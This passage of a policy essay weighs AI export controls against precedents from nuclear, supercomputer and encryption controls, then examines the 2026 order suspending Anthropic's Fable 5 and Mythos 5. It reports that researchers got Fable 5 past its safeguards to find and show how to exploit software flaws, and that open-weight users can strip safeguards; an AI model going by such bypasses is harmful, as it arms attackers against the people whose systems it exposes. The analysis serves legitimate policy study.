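3. The dangerous use differs from the ordinary one. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 3–5 percent, while a bomb needs about 90.
4. Inspectors can detect most cheating.
5. The line between the permitted and the forbidden stays meaningful, because the physics of a bomb doesn't change from year to year.
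6. Countries that go without get something in return. The Non-Proliferation Treaty promises them help with civilian nuclear power.

Even then, North Korea joined the treaty, left it and built a bomb.

Under the US Export Control Reform Act of 2018, officials who want to control an emerging technology must consider whether other countries are developing it, how the control would affect its development in the United States, and whether the control would limit its spread abroad. Cremean (2025) applies these criteria in *AI Export Controls* and concludes that controls on AI hardware have limited benefits even if run efficiently, and that many controls on AI software wouldn't work.

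### Supercomputers in the 1990s

The United States has tried to control computing power before. In the 1990s it required licences to export supercomputers, which can help design nuclear weapons, to countries such as China, Russia and India. The rules resembled recent controls on AI chips. Officials sorted countries into four tiers, set a lower performance limit for military buyers than for civilian ones, and measured computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, a forerunner of TPP.

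A 1998 Stanford study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, sets out three premises behind export controls on high-performance computers: that there were important military problems nobody could solve properly without one, that some countries of concern had the scientists and weapons programs to use them, and that the computers had features that made them controllable.

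The last premise was already doubtful. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) had found that governments couldn't effectively control the export of some computers. According to GAO, the study set the threshold at 7,000 MTOPS and concluded that controlling slower computers would cost too much, become increasingly ineffective, and damage the credibility of export controls in general.

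This line is the lower bound of controllability. An export threshold makes sense only if it is above that bound and below the performance that the dangerous uses require. That range was narrow in the mid-1990s, since national security work clustered at about 7,000 MTOPS and at 10,000 or more. The bound rises as ordinary computers improve, but designing a given weapon doesn't take more computing than before. Eventually the bound exceeds the performance that the dangerous uses require, and no threshold makes sense.

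The government kept raising its threshold:

| Date | Licence threshold in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| Before January 1996 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 2,000 |
| Late 2000 | 28,000 |
| Until January 2002 | 85,000 |
| From January 2002 | 190,000 |

The thresholds rose from 2,000 to 190,000 in six years, a 95-fold increase, or a doubling about every 11 months. This comparison is rough because the thresholds didn't all apply to the same buyers. William Reinsch, the under secretary of commerce in charge of export controls, began his defence of the policy in *Testimony of William A. Reinsch* (1998) by citing rapid technological progress, which he said had changed what was controllable, "like it or not".

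Buyers could also link several permitted computers. GAO's *Export Controls* reports that people had built clusters of up to 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts when the limit was 28,000. GAO called the system ineffective because it controlled individual machines, and buyers could get more performance by linking them. The Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* counts a cluster of ordinary personal computers as a high-performance computer.

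Congress required the president to justify each increase in the control threshold, and GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the justification still didn't fully meet the legal requirements. By then the government had replaced MTOPS with weighted teraflops.

### Encryption

Encryption was even harder to control, because people can copy it for almost nothing. American law treated strong encryption as a kind of weapon, so companies couldn't freely sell it abroad. Officials feared adversaries would use it to keep their messages secret. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how the knowledge spread anyway through academic papers and open-source software. Industry lobbied against the restrictions, and by 2000 the US government had lifted most of them.

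For much of the 1990s, American companies could generally export encryption software only with keys of 40 bits or fewer. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. A computer that tests a million keys a second can try them all in 13 days, and one a thousand times faster can do it in 18 minutes. As computers improved, the exportable software gave foreign banks less protection, while criminals could download stronger encryption.

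A National Academies study written while CoCom, the Cold War export-control committee, still existed advised governments to stop controlling software sold over the counter. It also judged that using the law to stop unauthorised flows of technical data over networks was impractical. Its advice that the first defence had to be protecting the data from theft now applies to model weights too.

### How AI chips differ

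AI chips resemble supercomputers more than encryption, and they are easier to control than supercomputers were. The clusters GAO described used parts anyone could buy, but training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips with high-bandwidth memory, and nearly all of them come from a few factories. A cluster of 20,000 H100s is also hard to hide because it needs about 28 megawatts of electricity, enough for a small town. Chinese companies can link weaker chips together, as Huawei does, but they can't yet make enough of them.

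Consumer chips are approaching the performance threshold for export controls. The most powerful gaming chips already fall within the controls, which is why BIS wrote an exception for them. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that Nvidia's data-center GPUs double in speed about every 17 months. If consumer chips improve at the same pace, the successors to a chip with a tenth of the restricted performance will reach today's threshold in less than five years. BIS would then have to raise the threshold, as officials did in the 1990s, or control ordinary computers.

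That wouldn't put a frontier cluster in every university, because training also depends on memory, fast connections and large numbers of chips. The supercomputer precedent is therefore a better guide to limits on single chips than to limits on whole data centers. Limits on data centers instead weaken because developers need less compute each year to get the same result.

### A worked example of threshold erosion

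Suppose the compute needed for a given capability halves every h months. A model that takes C₀ operations to train today will then take

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/h)

operations after t months. The research that Egan cites puts h at about eight months, and Amodei's guess of a fourfold gain each year puts it at six.

If today's model needs 10^26 operations, training it in 90 days takes about 19,500 H100s running at a third of their theoretical speed. An equally capable model would need fewer of the same chips in later years:

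| Years from now | H100s needed if h is eight months | H100s needed if h is six months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19,500 | 19,500 |
| 1 | 6,900 | 4,900 |
| 2 | 2,400 | 1,200 |
| 3 | 860 | 305 |
| 4 | 305 | 76 |

The November 2026 rule lets a data center provide a Chinese company with the equivalent of 758 H100s before the end-use control applies. On these figures, a company within that limit could eventually train a model equivalent to today's 10^26-operation model in 90 days. This would be possible by about March 2029 at the faster rate, or January 2030 at the slower one.

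Both rates are estimates for AI in general. Progress could slow, or a particular dangerous skill could need more compute than the average suggests. But any steady improvement eventually makes a fixed threshold ineffective, and slower improvement only delays this.

Meanwhile, the compute used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). At that rate, a developer that uses 10^26 operations today will use 64 times as many in three years. By then, a rule with a threshold of 10^26 operations would cover many ordinary commercial models but miss a small model as capable as today's large ones.

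Officials therefore face pressure to raise the threshold to spare ordinary products, and to lower it to keep withholding the same capability. The European Union's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations have high-impact capabilities. It lets officials update that figure but contains no formula for doing so. Officials setting the supercomputer controls faced the same two pressures, and they only ever raised the threshold.

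The erosion of export controls matters more to someone who wants to keep a particular capability from terrorists than to someone who only wants to preserve America's lead.

### What happens when developers publish the weights

Chip controls mainly hinder the training of a model. If the developer publishes the weights, others can use the model without repeating the training. A model with 2.8 trillion weights, the size of Moonshot's Kimi K3, needs at least 35 H100s to hold one copy at one byte per weight. That is less than a five-hundredth of the 19,500 needed for the example training run, and less than a twentieth of the November limit.

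A developer that publishes a model's weights can't take them back. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) treats this as a drawback of every open release, because a developer that runs a model on its own servers can monitor customers and cut them off. With published weights, a skilled user can also remove the safeguards.

American export rules can do little here. Even the 2025 control on model weights exempted open weights, and Washington can't require a license for downloads from a Chinese server. The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) notes that acting against foreign models outside US jurisdiction may require sanctions or other remedies under international law. Those might deter an American company from using a Chinese model, but they give a criminal gang no reason to avoid one.

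Open weights defeat a policy of denial that aims to keep a capability from everyone, because a terrorist group may need only one copy. They do less damage to a policy that aims to limit deployment, because a country that wants to run 50,000 copies still needs the chips. Compute denial can therefore remain viable as a policy towards China, but it is a poor way to keep a published model from small groups.

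### Chips, rented compute, weights and ideas

The six conditions give different results at each layer of AI:

| Condition | Chips | Rented compute | Model weights | Ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Yes, for now | Yes, for now | Only while secret | No |
| Few suppliers who agree | Few, and mostly aligned | Many, in many countries | Few at the frontier, but Chinese ones publish | No |
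| Separable dangerous uses | No | Partly, if providers check | Partly, if the developer hosts the model | No |
| Detectable violations | Large shipments, usually | Only with customer checks | Hard for theft, and almost impossible for downloads | No |
| Lasting threshold | No | No | No | None to set |
| Reward for abstaining | Access to chips, on changing terms | Access to American clouds | Access to hosted models, until Washington withdraws it | None |

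Chips are the easiest part of AI to keep from spreading, mainly because so few companies make them. Their civilian and military uses can't be separated, however, because a chip multiplies numbers the same way for a drug company as for a weapons laboratory. Ideas are the hardest to contain because researchers publish them and take them to their next job, as cryptographers did in the 1990s.

Rented compute is a mixed case because the provider can see some of what its customers are doing. According to Ansari, software that monitors power use, network traffic and chip activity has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model. Nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work, and its accuracy falls when customers divide the training among several providers. It also only distinguishes training from other computing, so a provider would need much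 more information to tell whether a model was for designing vaccines or weapons.

Ansari describes designs for chips that count their own operations and stop at a licensed maximum, which would make violations far easier to detect. Chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and it would take another four years for enough of them to reach data centers. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps halving every eight months, it will have fallen 300- to 4,000-fold by then.

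The last condition, a reward for abstaining, gets little attention in Washington. Current policy offers China no path to better access in return for safety commitments, although Belfield's proposed treaty would offer one. Partners do get chips, but Malaysia tightened its own controls in 2025 and still became subject to a licence requirement in 2026.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) concludes that "any single point of control will be circumvented" and recommends governing several layers at once, with compute thresholds for training and controls on access to finished models. Using several layers makes sense where they fail for different reasons. For example, a company that smuggles chips may still struggle to pass a developer's customer checks. But even together, controls on chips and hosted models cannot restrict access to model weights that are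 already public.

### Did compute become the aim?

Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue in *The LLM Mirage* that the whole approach is based on a mistake about what is dangerous. American officials said they were worried about chemical weapons, cyberattacks and other harms, but never defined the military uses of AI they wanted to prevent. They could count compute, so they wrote rules about it, and compute "steadily became the objective".

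According to Gupta and Reddie, the controls therefore miss weapons that need little compute. Ukraine's army runs models with a few million weights, about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models, on Nvidia computers roughly one-fourteenth as powerful as an H200. *Zhousidun*, a dataset of Chinese origin, is used to train software to identify the radar and missile parts of American and allied destroyers. Neither requires a computing cluster large enough for BIS to notice.

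The other result is unstable policy. When a threshold isn't tied to a stated harm, nobody can say what evidence would justify changing it. Gupta and Reddie think this is why the administration could withdraw the AI Diffusion Rule by citing the burden on companies, and then allow H200 sales in exchange for a share of the revenue, without showing that the risk had changed. They also point out that thresholds favour large companies, which can better afford to comply.

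The examples of small weapons show that chip controls can't stop military AI in general, though few supporters of the controls would claim they can. The largest models may still add dangers of their own. A ship detector can't find unknown flaws in a web browser, and in the July 2026 cyber tests, the leading closed models were well ahead of Kimi K3 and the other open models.

Gupta and Reddie would define weaponisation by intent and demonstrated capability, and set thresholds using regularly updated tests of what AI systems can do. That would tie the rules to harm. But their definition includes any system with an immediate capability to cause physical, digital or psychological harm. A general-purpose model that can find software flaws fits it whether a hospital or an army is using the model, so the definition still doesn't separate civilian from military uses. Officials also can't test a model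 until someone has trained it, but they can refuse a chip licence years earlier.

Supporters of compute controls reply that nothing else is as practical to regulate. As Ansari summarises their case, training needs physical sites that use a lot of power, governments can withhold chips, and operations are easy to count. None of this is true of data or algorithms. This argument supports using compute to decide which developers deserve a closer look, but it is weaker support for using compute to decide which models are dangerous. Ansari also finds that American and European rules have relied on compute figures reported by developers, with no independent way to verify them.

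Denial can also aim to limit how many AI agents China can run, in which case the number of chips is close to the target itself rather than a proxy for it. This weakens the critique as a point about measurement, but supporters of that aim have to admit that they are restricting China's economy as well as its weapons.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the government tried to control access to a finished model directly. Anthropic had released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations working on cyber defence in Project Glasswing.

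According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received a government order on 12 June to suspend access to two models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

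The order was an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department tells a single company that it needs a licence. These letters take effect without public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the department had used them fairly regularly for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but never this broadly.

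Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a power in the 2018 act to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is BIS's power to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using the second power against every foreign person. The letter also went against BIS's long-standing opinion that remote use of software is not an export.

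The legal case depends on what exactly the government was controlling. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers three possibilities:

- The weights fit export law best. But they stay on the company's servers when a customer uses the model, so a control on them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign staff, perhaps including people needed to fix the problem.
- Dangerous outputs might count as controlled technology if they contained information needed for a cyberattack.
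- A ban on all access is the hardest to justify. The government would have to show that the company's filters didn't work.

Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case to show how an attacker could exploit one. David Sacks said the method enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the finding was narrow, the flaws were minor, and other public models could find them too.

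Anthropic later tested that last claim. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested could produce the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, but it named the models, so the government could check it. If the result is right, the order withheld only what a foreign hacker could get elsewhere. The remaining argument for the order is that a similar bypass might have unlocked something worse, and Anthropic itself says that no safeguard is likely to be perfect.

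The department withdrew the controls in two steps. On 26 June it allowed a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5, and extended that access to their foreign employees and to Anthropic's. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes a post on X in which Howard Lutnick cited BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter and promised the government earlier access to future models.

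A customer with employees in Canada had sued, but the order ended before any court ruled on it. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to. The department has therefore given up the restriction while still claiming the power to impose one.

### What allies lost

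Allied governments and companies lost access along with everyone else. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) says the withdrawal weakened the cyber capabilities of allies around the world. A European Commission spokesman told Euronews (2026), "I would challenge you to find a more trusted partner than Europe." At that month's G7 summit, President Macron asked the United States not to keep the best AI to itself. Newsday reports that he also warned American companies they could lose value if they switched off access like a light.

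Lifting the order didn't restore equal access. According to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), the administration was still keeping allies from the most powerful models in early July. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports attempts at the G7 to renegotiate a "trusted partners" scheme. Such a scheme would restore some of the bargain that nonproliferation depends on, but only if partners believed the terms would last.

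Woodward and Rogoyski compare the order to American control of GPS. The United States deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. A satellite system costs billions and takes years to build, whereas a ministry can download a substitute for Fable 5 in an afternoon, though it may not be as good. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* says the best Chinese models reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does but are unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon.

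Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*, contrasts the embargo with the administration's campaign to export the American technology stack. The two policies conflict more sharply for models than for chips, because if Washington cuts off exports, a country keeps the chips it has already bought but loses access to a hosted model the same day.

Withholding an AI model can delay defenders more than adversaries. In Commey's mathematical model, adversaries and defenders who can't use a restricted AI model look for a substitute. The chance that a group still lacks one after t years is e^(−λt), where λ is the rate at which it finds substitutes. Commey's baseline sets λ at 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries, who can steal or copy models, and at 0.70 for ordinary defenders. At those rates, 39 percent of the adversaries and 50 percent of the defenders still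 lack a substitute after a year.

Those rates are assumptions, and withholding would favour defenders if they found substitutes faster. Commey also warns that the result doesn't make release the better policy, because unskilled attackers have few other routes to a powerful model and withholding delays them most. But the result is a reason to ask who has alternatives before restricting access. In June, a Chinese intelligence agency probably had more alternatives than a European hospital did.

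### Sorting users and sorting uses

Nationality was a poor way to sort users. A rule based on it barred a Canadian engineer in California but not an American criminal, and Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones. Sorting by organisation worked better, and the government had a list of approved organisations within two weeks. Such a list can cover a few hundred power companies and banks, but not the hundreds of millions of people to whom Anthropic says it had deployed Fable 5.

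The alternative is to allow some uses and block others. Anthropic's classifiers are smaller AI systems that read requests and block the ones that look harmful. The new one stops the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks more harmless programming work. Some of these mistakes are unavoidable, because defenders who want to repair a flaw and attackers who want to exploit it both start by asking the model to find it.

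Because harmful requests are rare, even an accurate filter can block mostly harmless ones. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 99 percent of those while wrongly blocking 1 percent of the rest. Out of a million requests, it stops 99 of the 100 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one blocked request in a hundred is harmful. A company may accept that error rate for hacking, where the harm can be large, but customers would soon leave if it filtered every subject with a military use this way.

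The developer of a hosted model can, to some extent, allow some uses and block others, which a chip seller can't do. BIS tried something similar for rented compute when it exempted recommender systems, but a data center operator can see much less of what its tenants are doing than a model developer can see of its customers' requests. If a model's weights are open, users can run it without an intermediary who could screen their requests.

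The Center for Data Innovation wants the government to show, before restricting a hosted model, that the dangerous capability isn't already available in open-weight or foreign models. Otherwise the restriction brings no security and drives customers to models that no American authority can patch, monitor or switch off. On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the capability that worried him, and whether his department had tested them all to the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).
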